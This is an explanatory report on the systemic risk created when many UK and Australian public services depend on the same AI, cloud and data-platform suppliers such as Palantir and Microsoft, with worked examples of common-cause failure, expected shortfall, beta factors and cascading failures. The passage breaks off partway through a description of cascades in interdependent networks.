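# Shared AI suppliers in government and the concentration of risk

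## One supplier across many public services

A shared supplier is a company whose product several public services depend on at the same time. Governments have decent reasons to buy this way, since one large contract often costs less than ten small ones and a system that already works in one department looks like a safe choice for the next. But each department tends to judge the risk only for itself. A hospital trust, a police force and a tax office may each conclude, correctly, that they could cope with a week of disruption from their main software supplier. If they all use the same supplier, all three will be disrupted at once, and each has planned only for disruption to its own service.

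This problem predates artificial intelligence, because most public bodies already rented their computing from the same few firms, but AI adds to what they share.

### Palantir in the United Kingdom

Palantir is an American data-analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded. Its main products, Foundry and Gotham, combine scattered datasets in a single interface that staff can search, according to Business Chief's *Palantir Faces Backlash Over £600m UK Government Contracts*. Its largest customer is the US government, followed by the British government.

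*The state of Palantir* (Wilding) traces how the company got into the National Health Service (NHS). In March 2020 Palantir offered to help build a store of Covid-19 data free of charge. By December it had a two-year, £23.5m contract to continue the work, and in November 2023 a consortium it led won the contract for the Federated Data Platform, which links data from NHS trusts across the country. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, compared the free offer to a magazine subscription with discounted first issues. The platform could cost up to £330m, and the government has since said that the contract will end in March 2029 (EuropeanPowell, 2026, *One end date is not an exit*). Palantir, citing its own figures, credits the platform with 110,000 additional operations and a 6.8% rise in cancer diagnoses.

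The Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir a contract of about £240m in December 2025 without competition. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, found that the ministry did not publish it afterwards. The contract covers data integration, analytics and AI, including predictive maintenance software that estimates when a part will fail so that Royal Navy ships spend less time out of service. Cadwalladr, Young and Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, also found £15m of "cloud support" for the agency that designs and makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The ministry would neither confirm nor deny this.

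The smaller customers are more varied. Bedfordshire Police's contract was a pilot for a national intelligence database. Coventry council bought the software for children's services, then renewed the contract for £750,000, 50% more than before, according to The Nerve's *Palantir* page. The Home Office, the energy system operator and the financial conduct regulator also have contracts.

The best available total for Palantir's UK public contracts is just over £992m since 2014, from *Revealed* (Colbert, 2026), published by the British investigative news outlet the Nerve. About £372m of this has not yet been paid, and will be paid in full only if the NHS and defence contracts run to their full value. The total is 48% above the £670m that the Nerve reported in January. Part of the rise comes from new contracts, and part from better records obtained through freedom of information requests. Unlike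 Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Palantir is not on the government's list of 36 strategic suppliers, each of which has an official who oversees its dealings with the whole of government.

### The layers of dependence

Services can share a supplier at several layers, and a buyer normally sees only the top one.

Data centres form the bottom layer. Governments largely rent them as cloud services, which are storage and computing power that a supplier runs and a customer reaches over a network. Three American companies (AWS, Microsoft and Google) held almost two thirds of the world market in 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. Data platforms, such as Palantir's products, sit above the cloud and join records from different systems. Foundation models form the next layer. These are large general-purpose AI models on which developers build many separate applications. The layer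 nearest the user consists of office software, which increasingly includes an AI assistant, and agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a study of AI in British finance, points out that a small number of firms supply foundation models and that the infrastructure those firms rely on is even more concentrated. A council might buy a chatbot from a local company while a tax department buys a document-summarising tool from a consultancy. The two contracts would name different suppliers, but both tools may still send their text to the same foundation model, running in the same cloud.

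Something similar already happens with ordinary cloud computing. Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?* examined data from Tussell, a firm that tracks British government contracts, and found only one of the large cloud companies, AWS, listed under its own name. Nearly everything else went through about 30 resellers, such as Bytes, Capgemini and Softcat, so a department's list of suppliers shows the reseller instead of the cloud company. After matching resellers to the clouds they sell, the article found that 95% of public bodies spent money on these very large "hyperscale" clouds in 2023/24, or 99% if software that runs on them is included. The count includes 21 of 22 government departments, 270 of 271 NHS organisations and 55 of 64 police bodies.

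The spending figures are less reliable than the head count. Computer Weekly put hyperscale spending at £9.9bn, including about £1bn each by the Ministry of Defence and the tax authority, but some of that probably paid for consultancy, which resellers also sell.

Computer Weekly's *Data dive* used public internet records to map the outward-facing systems of 19 departments and 10 councils, and found 2,823 connections. About two thirds of them (1,894) lead to infrastructure that government bodies run themselves. Microsoft, Google and AWS account for 867 of the 929 that lead to contracted-out infrastructure.

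A count of connections understates the dependence on outside suppliers, because it gives no weight to what each connection does. Outside suppliers handle much of the routing, email and identity checking, and if those services stop, a working server in a government building can become unreachable. Using several suppliers does not necessarily help. Microsoft mostly provides routing and internal identity management, while Google mainly provides domain verification and secure sign-in. Neither is set up to take over from the other, so a department that depends on both has no backup for either.

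A government body can also depend on a supplier through another government body. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes small agencies that use a larger department's systems. The Senate's department, the House of Representatives' department and the Parliamentary Budget Office all rely on the Department of Parliamentary Services for their computing. They therefore depend on any supplier that department shares with the rest of government, even if they have no contract with it.

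### What contract values miss

Microsoft is the largest supplier by contract value, although Palantir, in second place, attracts most of the political attention, including from a House of Commons committee. *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) counts 2,224 AI contracts worth £5.2bn between January 2018 and October 2026. Microsoft has £1.03bn of that, about a fifth, and Palantir has £670m, about an eighth. The gap has narrowed quickly. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) put Microsoft's total at nearly three times Palantir's, using data from the same tracker from November 2025, a month before Palantir's large defence award.

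Neither figure measures shared dependence well. About £1bn of Microsoft's total is a single contract for a supercomputer used by one customer, the Met Office. Without it, Microsoft would almost disappear from the table, even though its software is used throughout Whitehall. This is because Piggott selects contracts by AI keywords in their titles and descriptions, and an assistant added as an extra feature of an office licence may never produce such a contract. In the opinion piece *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, Bill McCluggage, a former director of IT strategy at the Cabinet Office, argues more broadly that nobody notices Microsoft's dominance as a risk because it largely requires no tender. The Australian evidence also suggests this.

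Pan and colleagues examined 101 statements in which Australian agencies disclose how they use AI. They report that a "significant proportion" of the agencies list Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, as a primary AI application. These include the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets the government's AI policy. The agencies mostly got Copilot through existing licences and procurement channels. Pan and colleagues give no figure for the proportion, and another 72 eligible agencies had published no statement, so the findings show a pattern of adoption but not its extent.

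AI is still a small part of what governments spend on technology. *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (Horton, 2025) puts AI contracts at roughly 2.5% of the value of all British public contracts for IT services and software. Most of governments' current exposure to shared suppliers comes from ordinary cloud and office products, and the same companies are now supplying AI.

### Four events that can reach every customer

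An outage, a product flaw, a successful attack, or a withdrawal of service can affect all of a shared supplier's customers at once.

An outage is the easiest to see. The product stops, users notice within minutes, and engineers start work on restoring it.

A flaw can go unnoticed for much longer because the product keeps running. If a widely used model gives skewed answers about some group of people, it gives them to every office that asks. A participant in Lyu and colleagues' interviews on AI in British local government described a near miss. A social worker had asked Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different" from what the assessment contained. She read it and caught the error, which could otherwise have led to the wrong care plan. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but the safeguard in this case was one person reading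 carefully, and many offices use the same assistant.

In a compromise, an attacker breaks into the supplier and gains whatever access it has to its customers. Computer Weekly cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as the model for this, and notes that departments that treat a supplier's gateway as a black box may be unable to detect the intruder.

*The AI Resilience Gap* covers versions of these three dangers for finance. Governments also face a fourth, withdrawal, which differs from the others because it is a decision, made by the supplier, a court or a foreign state. In 2025 Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft says that it never stopped serving the court itself. In 2026 the US government temporarily placed export controls on two of Anthropic's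 AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The House of Lords Library presents these cases alongside the view of Matthias Bauer, a trade-policy researcher, who is "highly sceptical" that Washington would ever switch off digital services across Europe or Britain. Both cases were narrower than the shutdown Bauer doubts, so they show that a government can order a withdrawal but not how likely a general one is.

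How far any of these events spreads depends on what the customers share. Two departments that run the same software on separate servers will not both lose it when one server fails, but they will share any flaw in its code. Separate servers also offer no protection if the supplier has to stop serving both departments. In response to questions about Palantir, the Ministry of Defence said that all data in the software remains sovereign and under the ministry's ownership. Even if accurate, that assurance does not cover a defective update or an end to support.

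### Systemic risk

This kind of danger is usually called systemic risk, the risk that a whole set of connected services fails rather than just one. The idea comes from finance, where the standard worry was that losses would spread from one bank to the next. The failure of a shared supplier can do similar damage without spreading from customer to customer, because every customer depends on the supplier directly.

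*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) adapts the concept of systemic risk to AI. It compares definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and takes four criteria from them: how large and widespread the harm is, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm may be irreversible, and whether the system is so interconnected that failures spread in ways nobody can fully predict. It also distinguishes four levels at which AI can produce such a risk.

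- Single-model: very many institutions adopt one model or platform, and its failure shows up in all of them. The result is a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that they share the same weaknesses.
- Multi-model: different models fail in the same way, for instance because developers trained them on similar data.
- Model-platform: AI inside a large online platform sets off feedback loops or spreads harmful behaviour. Their example is the chatbot Grok, which produced intimate images of people without consent, at scale, on the social network X.
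- Model-institution: AI becomes part of policing, finance or administration and changes how the institution works. A predictive policing system that learns from biased records will keep sending officers to the same places.

Public services that share a supplier fall mainly under the single-model level, or under the multi-model level where departments have deliberately bought different models. The scheme fits the bottom layer less well, because a cloud failure can take down a hundred applications even when every model works as designed. The scheme also only classifies risks and does not estimate how likely they are.

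Hacker and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for presuming that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold can catch a huge model that few institutions rely on and miss a smaller one that critical infrastructure depends on. The criticism seems right for government suppliers. A data platform that joins up hospital records matters because of who depends on it, which training compute doesn't measure.

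The *International AI Safety Report* gave this subject less space in its second edition than in its first. The first edition (2025), an expert review backed by some 30 governments, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It warned that widespread use of a few general-purpose models could leave finance, healthcare and other critical sectors open to systemic failure if one model had a problem, and it found little research on predicting or preventing this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes reliance on a few models as a source of single points of failure, but it no longer has a section on the topic, and its chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy. The editors had narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which does not imply that the earlier concern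 had gone away.

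## When total risk exceeds the sum of separate risks

One of Hacker and colleagues' criteria for systemic risk is that the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms. A shared supplier doesn't automatically meet this criterion. If harms simply add up, moving five services to one supplier with the same failure rate doesn't change the average yearly loss, though the losses occur together instead of one at a time. The total exceeds the sum only if another condition also holds, and four such conditions are plausible in government.

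### Five services, two arrangements

Suppose five public services each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure causes one unit of harm. The unit could be a million pounds or a thousand cancelled appointments, as long as it is the same for all five.

In one arrangement, the services use unrelated suppliers and their failures are independent, so the failure of one doesn't change the chances of another failing. In the other, all five depend on a single supplier that fails in 2% of years, and when it fails, they all fail. This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because of a cause they share. Each department faces the same 2% annual risk in both arrangements.

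If failures are independent, the chance that all five services get through the year without failing is 0.98⁵, or 90.39%. The chance that exactly one fails is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.22%. The factor of 5 is there because any of the five services could be the one that fails. The same method gives the other rows.

| Services failing in the year | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
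| 0 | 90.39% | 98% |
| 1 | 9.22% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.376% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 2% |

When five services fail independently, two or more fail in the same year in 0.38% of years, about one year in 260. When they share a cause of failure, all five fail together in 2% of years, or one in 50. Sharing also makes years with no failures more common, since at least one service fails in 9.6% of years when failures are independent and in only 2% when the cause is shared.

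Expected loss is the average loss, found by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. It is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 for the shared supplier and 5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.1 for the independent services. The two are equal because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if failures are correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. A government that cared only about its average loss would therefore have no reason to avoid sharing a supplier.

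Five failures in one year are harder for most governments to deal with than five spread over fifty years. Insurers have the same difficulty. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites remarks by Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price the correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. Such a failure can happen without an outside trigger like a storm, and it has no obvious scale of severity.

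It can also be hard to tell which column of the table applies to a government. A government that buys from five companies may still belong in the right-hand column if all the products run on the same foundation model.

### Measuring the tail

Tail risk is the risk of rare outcomes that are much worse than the average. Finance has two common measures of it, and in this example they rank the arrangements differently.

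Value at risk, the older of the two measures, is the smallest loss that has no more than a 3% chance of being exceeded when set at the 97% level. With independent failures, the chance of losing any service is 9.6%, which is above the 3% limit, but the chance of losing more than one is only 0.38%, so the value at risk is 1. With the shared supplier, the chance of losing any service is 2%, so the value at risk is 0. This measure therefore ranks the shared supplier as safer, even though it is far more likely to knock out all five services at once.

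The ranking depends on the confidence level. At the 99% level, value at risk is 1 for the independent services and 5 for the shared supplier. The shared supplier's figure jumps from 0 to 5 when the level moves by two percentage points, which makes it a poor guide to a risk whose probability nobody knows that precisely.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, trace the problem to what value at risk measures, which is the smallest loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The size of losses beyond that threshold does not affect the measure. They argue that it is more natural to measure the average loss in those cases, called the expected shortfall. Here, that is the average loss in the worst 3% of cases.

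For the shared supplier, the worst 3% of years consist of the 2% in which all five services fail and another 1% in which none fail. The average is (0.02 × 5 + 0.01 × 0) ÷ 0.03, or 3.33.

If failures are independent, the worst 3% of years include every year with two or more failures. Such years make up 0.384% of all years and contribute 0.0078 to the expected loss, which is the total of 0.1 minus the 0.0922 from single-failure years. The remaining 2.616 percentage points are single-failure years, which contribute 0.0262. Adding the two contributions and dividing by 0.03 gives an average loss of 1.13 in the worst 3% of years.

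The worst 3% of years includes only some of the single-failure years, because there are far too many to fit. Acerbi and Tasche's definition accounts for this by subtracting the excess. Averaging over every year with at least one failure would cover 9.6% of years instead of the worst 3%.

Expected shortfall therefore puts the two arrangements in the order most people would expect, with the shared supplier about three times worse.

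### Why correlation alone cannot pass the sum

The five departments could also work out expected shortfall separately. Each has a 2% chance of losing 1, so its average loss in the worst 3% of years is 0.02 ÷ 0.03, or about 0.67. The five shortfalls add up to 3.33, the same as for the shared supplier.

This is no coincidence. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". In terms of losses, they are:

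- A loss that is at least as large in every outcome carries at least as much risk.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Adding a certain loss raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- The risk of a combination is never more than the sum of the risks of its parts.

The last property is called subadditivity, and value at risk lacks it. In the example, each of the five independent services has a value at risk of 0 at the 97% level, so the sum is 0, but together they have a value at risk of 1. This can also happen when losses are not all-or-nothing. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) gives an example with two independent losses that can take any size and are occasionally enormous. At the 99% level, each loss has a value at risk of 98, for a sum of 196, but together they have a value at risk of about 203.

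Expected shortfall is subadditive, and Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that can be applied to the five services. In a record of 1,000 years, the government's expected shortfall is the average total harm over the 30 years with the greatest total harm. Any one service's average harm in those 30 years cannot exceed its average in its own worst 30 years. This holds for each of the five services, so the government's expected shortfall cannot exceed the sum of their separate figures.

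The expected shortfall of the whole equals the sum of the separate expected shortfalls when all the services have their worst years at the same time, as they do with a shared supplier. Tasche notes that, in general, the total cannot exceed this sum, and that it reaches the sum when one underlying factor drives all the losses in the same direction. According to *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), a good measure ought to behave this way, because it then gives credit for spreading risks but none for holding several risks with a single cause.

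For public services, the result means that correlation can remove all the benefit of having five separate risks, but cannot raise the total risk any further. If the departments' harms simply add together and each department's own figures are right, the sum of their expected shortfalls already accounts for the risk from a shared supplier. It is a mistake to assume that the total must be well below that sum.

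A finance ministry could make that error if it pooled the five services' reserves, assumed their failures were independent, and set aside 1.13 instead of 3.33. If the services in fact shared a supplier, the ministry would face a bill of 5 in one year out of 50. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* makes a related objection to capital rules for insurers and banks. When a rule lets two merged firms hold less capital than they held apart, the risk of losses beyond that capital can rise. The paper proposes an extra condition for regulators and finds that value at risk at a suitable level is the cheapest rule that meets it. That finding doesn't make value at risk a good way to compare the two arrangements here, but the paper's objection is a good argument against cutting a reserve because of diversification that nobody has checked.

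### Four ways past the sum

The bound depends on three assumptions: the total harm is the sum of each service's harm, each service is equally likely to fail under either arrangement, and the departments' figures are complete. If any of these is false, the total can exceed the sum.

#### Harm that grows faster than the number of failures

Some services can replace one another. When one hospital closes, ambulances go to the next, so the harm from the closure depends on whether the next one is open.

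In a simple model, harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail, so one failure causes a harm of 1, two cause 4 and five cause 25. Assessing each service separately leaves out the extra harm because it considers only one failure at a time. The separate risks still add up to 5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.1.

The sum of the separate risks omits the extra harm when services fail together. Squaring adds a harm of 2 for every pair that fails together, and five services make ten pairs. Two independent services both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the pairs add 10 × 2 × 0.0004 = 0.008 and the expected harm is 0.108. With a shared supplier, any two services both fail with probability 0.02, so the pairs add 0.4 and the expected harm is 0.5, five times the sum of the separate risks. Expected shortfall also rises, from 3.33 to 0.5 ÷ 0.03, or about 16.7. This does not violate subadditivity,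 which applies when the total loss is the sum of the separate losses, because here the total is larger than that sum when services fail together.

These figures are at or near the ends of the possible range. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) reviews the result that, if harm grows at an increasing rate with the total loss and each separate risk is held fixed, expected harm is greatest when one common factor drives all the risks. *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums* (Yin and Zhu, 2016) gives a new proof of this and of its counterpart, that expected harm is smallest when the failures never coincide. In the example, that minimum is exactly 0.1. Independent services come close to it, at 0.108, while a fully shared supplier produces the maximum.

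How fast harm grows in practice is much less certain. Finance offers some support for faster-than-proportional growth. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that economic disruption tends to rise disproportionately as more banks fail at once.

Health care has a closer example. In May 2021, ransomware (malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays) hit an organisation with four hospitals in San Diego County, which together handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two nearby emergency departments whose own systems were working normally. They compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before:

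- Daily visits rose by 15%, from 218 to 251.
- Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%.
- The median wait for a room went from 21 minutes to 31.
- The number of patients who left without seeing a clinician rose by 128%.

A modest rise in patients came with a much larger rise in people who went without care, as one would expect of a service already close to its limit. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but stroke patients did not wait significantly longer for a scan or for clot-dissolving drugs. Visits stayed high in the four weeks after the attack, so part of the increase may have had another cause.

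The study covers only one attack, so it cannot show whether harm grows with the square of the number of failures or at some other rate. It does show why it matters whether neighbouring departments can still work. The two departments could take the extra patients because they did not depend on the infected systems.

For other services the effect may be weak or even reversed. A tax office and a parks department do not substitute for each other, so their harms probably just add. A shared failure can also be easier to repair than five separate ones. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that every user who adopts a provider's corrected model benefits from the same fix. If that reduced the harm of five simultaneous failures from 5 to 3, the shared supplier's expected harm would be 0.06, well below the sum of the separate risks.

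#### Failures that cause other failures

The calculations so far keep each service's chance of failure at 2%. That is wrong if one service can bring down another.

Suppose that the other four services rely on the fifth to check identities and cannot work without it. Each service still has a 2% chance per year of a fault of its own. The fifth fails in 2% of years, but each of the others fails if either it or the fifth has a fault, which happens in 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, of years. The expected loss is 0.02 + 4 × 0.0396, or 0.178, compared with 0.1 when the five faults are considered separately. This time the average loss rises even if harm grows only in proportion to the number of failures.

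A department that knew about the dependence would record 3.96% instead of 2%, and the five figures would again add up to the total. So the excess is only the risk that departments miss because they don't know what they depend on. In real networks, where one failure can set off a chain of others, it is hard for departments to know everything they depend on.

#### A target worth more to attackers

When five services move to one supplier, they also become a single target. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models AI agents that all run on one foundation model. An accident such as a faulty update acts as an ordinary common cause of failure, but a deliberate attack is different because the attacker chooses the target. If the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the number of users while the difficulty of breaking in stays the same, the risk all users share rises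 as more join.

In the five-service example, suppose that accidents and attacks each account for half of the 2% annual failure rate. If sharing doubles the rate of successful attacks, the supplier fails in 3% of years. Expected loss rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Expected shortfall over the worst 3% of years rises from 3.33 to 5, because all five services now fail in each of those years.

The doubling is an illustration, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their own parameters as illustrative too. Their conclusion also depends on the cost of breaking in staying the same as a supplier gains customers. A supplier with more customers can afford better security, and if breaking in becomes harder as fast as the payoff grows, the effect disappears.

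#### Assessments that leave out other people's losses

The remaining possibility is that the assessments leave out some harm, because a department usually counts only the harm a failure would do to its own service. If each failure also did a harm of 0.5 to other services, the five assessments would still add up to 0.1, but the true expected loss would be 0.15.

Total risk can exceed the sum of separate risks whether or not the services share anything, but sharing makes the gap harder to see. A hospital may plan to send patients elsewhere during an outage, which works as long as the other hospital's systems are up. Two departments may each plan to call in the same contractor's engineers. Similarly, British rules require financial firms to consider whether they could replace a supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* notes that the answer depends on how many other firms would be looking for a replacement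 on the same day, which no single firm can fully observe.

The gap between total risk and the sum of separate risks affects decisions as well as records. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each party considers only its own losses when it decides how much to spend on prevention. They all therefore spend too little, and the shortfall grows with the damage that each could pass on to the others.

### If the shared supplier fails less often

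All the comparisons so far, apart from the one about attacks, give the shared supplier the same 2% failure rate as the suppliers it replaces. Its defenders can fairly object that a large company can employ engineers and security staff that five small ones could not, and that it has to find and fix a fault only once. If it fails less often, the average loss falls, which may justify the greater risk of a very large loss.

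How much less often a shared supplier must fail to match independent ones depends on what the government is trying to protect. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, a shared supplier that fails with probability q produces an expected harm of 25q, compared with 0.108 for the independent suppliers. These are equal when q is 0.108 ÷ 25, or 0.43%, so the shared supplier has to fail about 4.6 times less often than each of the suppliers it replaces. The same method gives the break-even rate for other aims.

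| What must not get worse | Highest failure rate for the shared supplier | How many times better than 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2% | 1 |
| Expected harm, if it grows with the number failing to the power 1.5 | 0.92% | 2.2 |
| Expected shortfall over the worst 3% | 0.68% | 2.9 |
| Expected harm, if it grows with the square | 0.43% | 4.6 |

The requirement gets stricter as more services join. With ten services, and harm that grows with the square of the number that fail, the shared supplier has to fail in fewer than 0.24% of years, about 8.5 times less often than each separate supplier. The requirement is looser if the separate suppliers were not independent to begin with, for example because they all rented from the same cloud provider.

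Across a wide range of failure rates, sharing a supplier is good for every department but bad for the government as a whole. Suppose the shared supplier fails in 1% of years. Each department that moves to it halves its own risk, and the expected loss halves to 0.05. But expected shortfall rises from 1.13 to 1.67, and the expected squared harm more than doubles, from 0.108 to 0.25. Beale and colleagues found the same conflict in their models of banks. A bank that diversifies lowers its own chance of failure, but when many banks diversify in similar ways, the chance that several fail together can rise. Better assessments by individual departments would not remove the problem, because each department is already choosing correctly given its own risk.

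A good track record cannot show whether a supplier meets the 0.43% standard. A supplier that fails in 2% of years has an 82% chance of going ten years without a failure, and one that only just meets the standard has a 96% chance, so a ten-year record barely distinguishes them. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.43% would take roughly 690 years without a failure. The evidence has to come from more frequent events, such as short outages and near misses, and from tests of whether the supplier can recover.

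## How one failure reaches many services

When several public services stop on the same day, either one cause has hit them all or one of them has brought down the others. A flood that ruins every server in a building is a shared cause. Engineers call it a cascade when a failure spreads from one system to another that depends on it. For example, if an identity service fails, the benefits office can no longer check who its claimants are.

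People often confuse cascades with failures from a shared cause because both produce a cluster of outages. The order of events doesn't settle which one occurred. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024), a paper on nuclear plants, models shared causes that make components fail at staggered times, which would look like a cascade from outside. A more useful test is whether the other services would have survived if somebody had protected the one that failed first. They would have in a cascade, but not if all the failures had a shared cause.

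The US nuclear regulator's definition of a common-cause failure, which the paper quotes, also covers hidden defects. A component counts if it would have failed when needed, so a backup that would not start counts even if nobody has tried to start it.

### The beta factor

A backup is worth less if it can fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. Nuclear engineers usually estimate how much less with the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming and describes as still the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The method splits each component's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

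λ = λ(independent) + λ(common cause)

The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's total failure rate that is due to common causes. The model assumes that a common-cause event disables every component in the group.

Suppose a system and its backup each fail in 2% of years, and β, the share of those failures that come from a shared cause, is 10%. The shared cause then takes out both in 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of years. Each also fails independently in 1.8% of years, and the probability that both do so in the same year is 0.018², or about 0.03%. In total, both fail in about 0.23% of years. If all their failures were independent, the figure would be 0.02², or 0.04%, so a shared cause behind only a tenth of failures makes the loss of both nearly six times as likely.

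The same calculation for other values of β, and for a second backup, gives these results.

| β | System and one backup both fail | System and two backups all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| 30% | 0.62% | 0.60% |

If the systems had no shared cause of failure, a second backup would make total failure fifty times rarer. With β at 10%, it lowers the risk only from 0.23% to 0.20%. Adding more backups cannot bring the risk below 0.2%, called the risk floor, because every system shares the cause of that remaining risk.

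For well-designed equipment, β is typically about 1% to 10%, and it is higher when components share a design, an environment or a maintenance team. Assessors often have to estimate it with little failure data. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes a method in which assessors use their judgement to grade the equipment from A to E in eight categories. Each grade is worth a set number of points, and β is the total divided by 51,000. It ranges from 0.1% for equipment with the best grade in every category to 30% for equipment with the worst.

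Those values should not be applied to a government's software, because copies of a faulty program go wrong on the same input, while pumps of the same design wear out at different times. If a department's backup runs the same version of the same product, its β for software faults is probably close to 1. At exactly 1, the model gives the same result as the shared supplier in the five-service example. The department's β for fires may still be low if the backup is in another city, so it needs a separate estimate for each kind of danger.

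The beta factor is also crude for groups larger than two, because some causes disable only part of a group. Suppose five services each fail in 2% of years, and any two of them fail together in 0.23% of years. One fault shared by all five could produce that second figure, and all five would then fail together about once in 500 years. Ten separate faults, each shared by a different pair, could also produce it, but all five would then fail together about once in a million years. An auditor who compared the services two at a time could not tell which was the case.

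Engineers describe failures that affect several components at once with alpha factors, which are the fractions of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. These are harder to estimate than the failure rate of a single component because, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out, there is generally plenty of data on how often one component fails and very little on how often several fail together. Governments have the same difficulty, since most of them record outages by department.

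### Failures that spread through dependence

The inoperability input-output model estimates how far a failure spreads. Haimes and Jiang developed it in 2001 by adapting Wassily Leontief's analysis of how industries depend on each other's products, according to *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022). A service's "inoperability" is the share of its normal function that it has lost, from 0% to 100%.

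The model needs a number for each dependence. If the benefits service depends on the identity service at 0.8, it loses 0.8 percentage points of function for every point the identity service loses. Suppose that a fault halves the function of the identity service, that the tax service depends on the identity service at 0.6, and that a payments service depends on the benefits and tax services at 0.5 each.

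| Service | Calculation | Function lost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Initial fault | 50% |
| Benefits | 0.8 × 50 | 40% |
| Tax | 0.6 × 50 | 30% |
| Payments | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 | 35% |

The payments service loses more than a third of its function even though it never uses the identity service. Its managers could check every system they deal with directly and still not find the cause.

With more services, the dependencies are easier to write as a matrix, A, whose entries show how strongly each service depends on each of the others. If c lists the initial faults and q the final losses, then q = Aq + c, so q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) gives a step-by-step version in which each round of losses causes the next, and notes that the losses settle down only if A is stable, meaning that the knock-on losses eventually die away.

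Loops make the losses larger. Suppose the identity service also depends on payments, at 0.2. Its initial loss of 50% reduces payments, which reduces identity further, and so on. This fairly weak link makes all four services worse off, with losses settling at about 58% for identity, 47% for benefits, 35% for tax and 41% for payments.

In 2004, Santos and Haimes extended the model to measure losses in money by multiplying each sector's inoperability by its normal output. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) describes Dietzenbacher and Miller's objection that the model is ordinary input-output analysis in different notation. Leontief's equations already give the change in each sector's output, and dividing that change by normal output gives the inoperability.

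The objection seems right about the mathematics, and it raises a practical problem. Input-output tables record what industries buy from one another, but spending is a bad guide to how much a public service needs something. A benefits office may spend a tiny part of its budget on identity checks and still be unable to pay anyone without them. A government would instead have to get its figures on dependence from staff, exercises and past outages.

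Even good figures would describe a service's dependence at only one moment. If the office can pay claimants from last month's file for a week, its dependence is near zero on the first day and near one by the second week. The model also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the disruption, whereas many systems work normally up to some level of disruption and then stop. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* notes that computable general equilibrium models, another family of economic models, can represent nonlinear effects and the use of substitutes.

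### Networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) is a physics study of two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a power grid whose stations need a computer network to control them, while the computer network needs the stations for electricity.

In their model, every node (a station or a computer) depends on one partner in the other network, and the partner depends on it. The cascade runs as follows:

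1. A random share of the nodes in one network fails, and their partners fail with them.
2. The survivors in that network, having lost links, break up into clusters.
3. Every node outside the largest cluster stops working, and so does its partner.
4. The other network, now smaller, breaks up in the same way and causes more failures in the first.
5. This goes back and forth until no more nodes fail or nothing is left.

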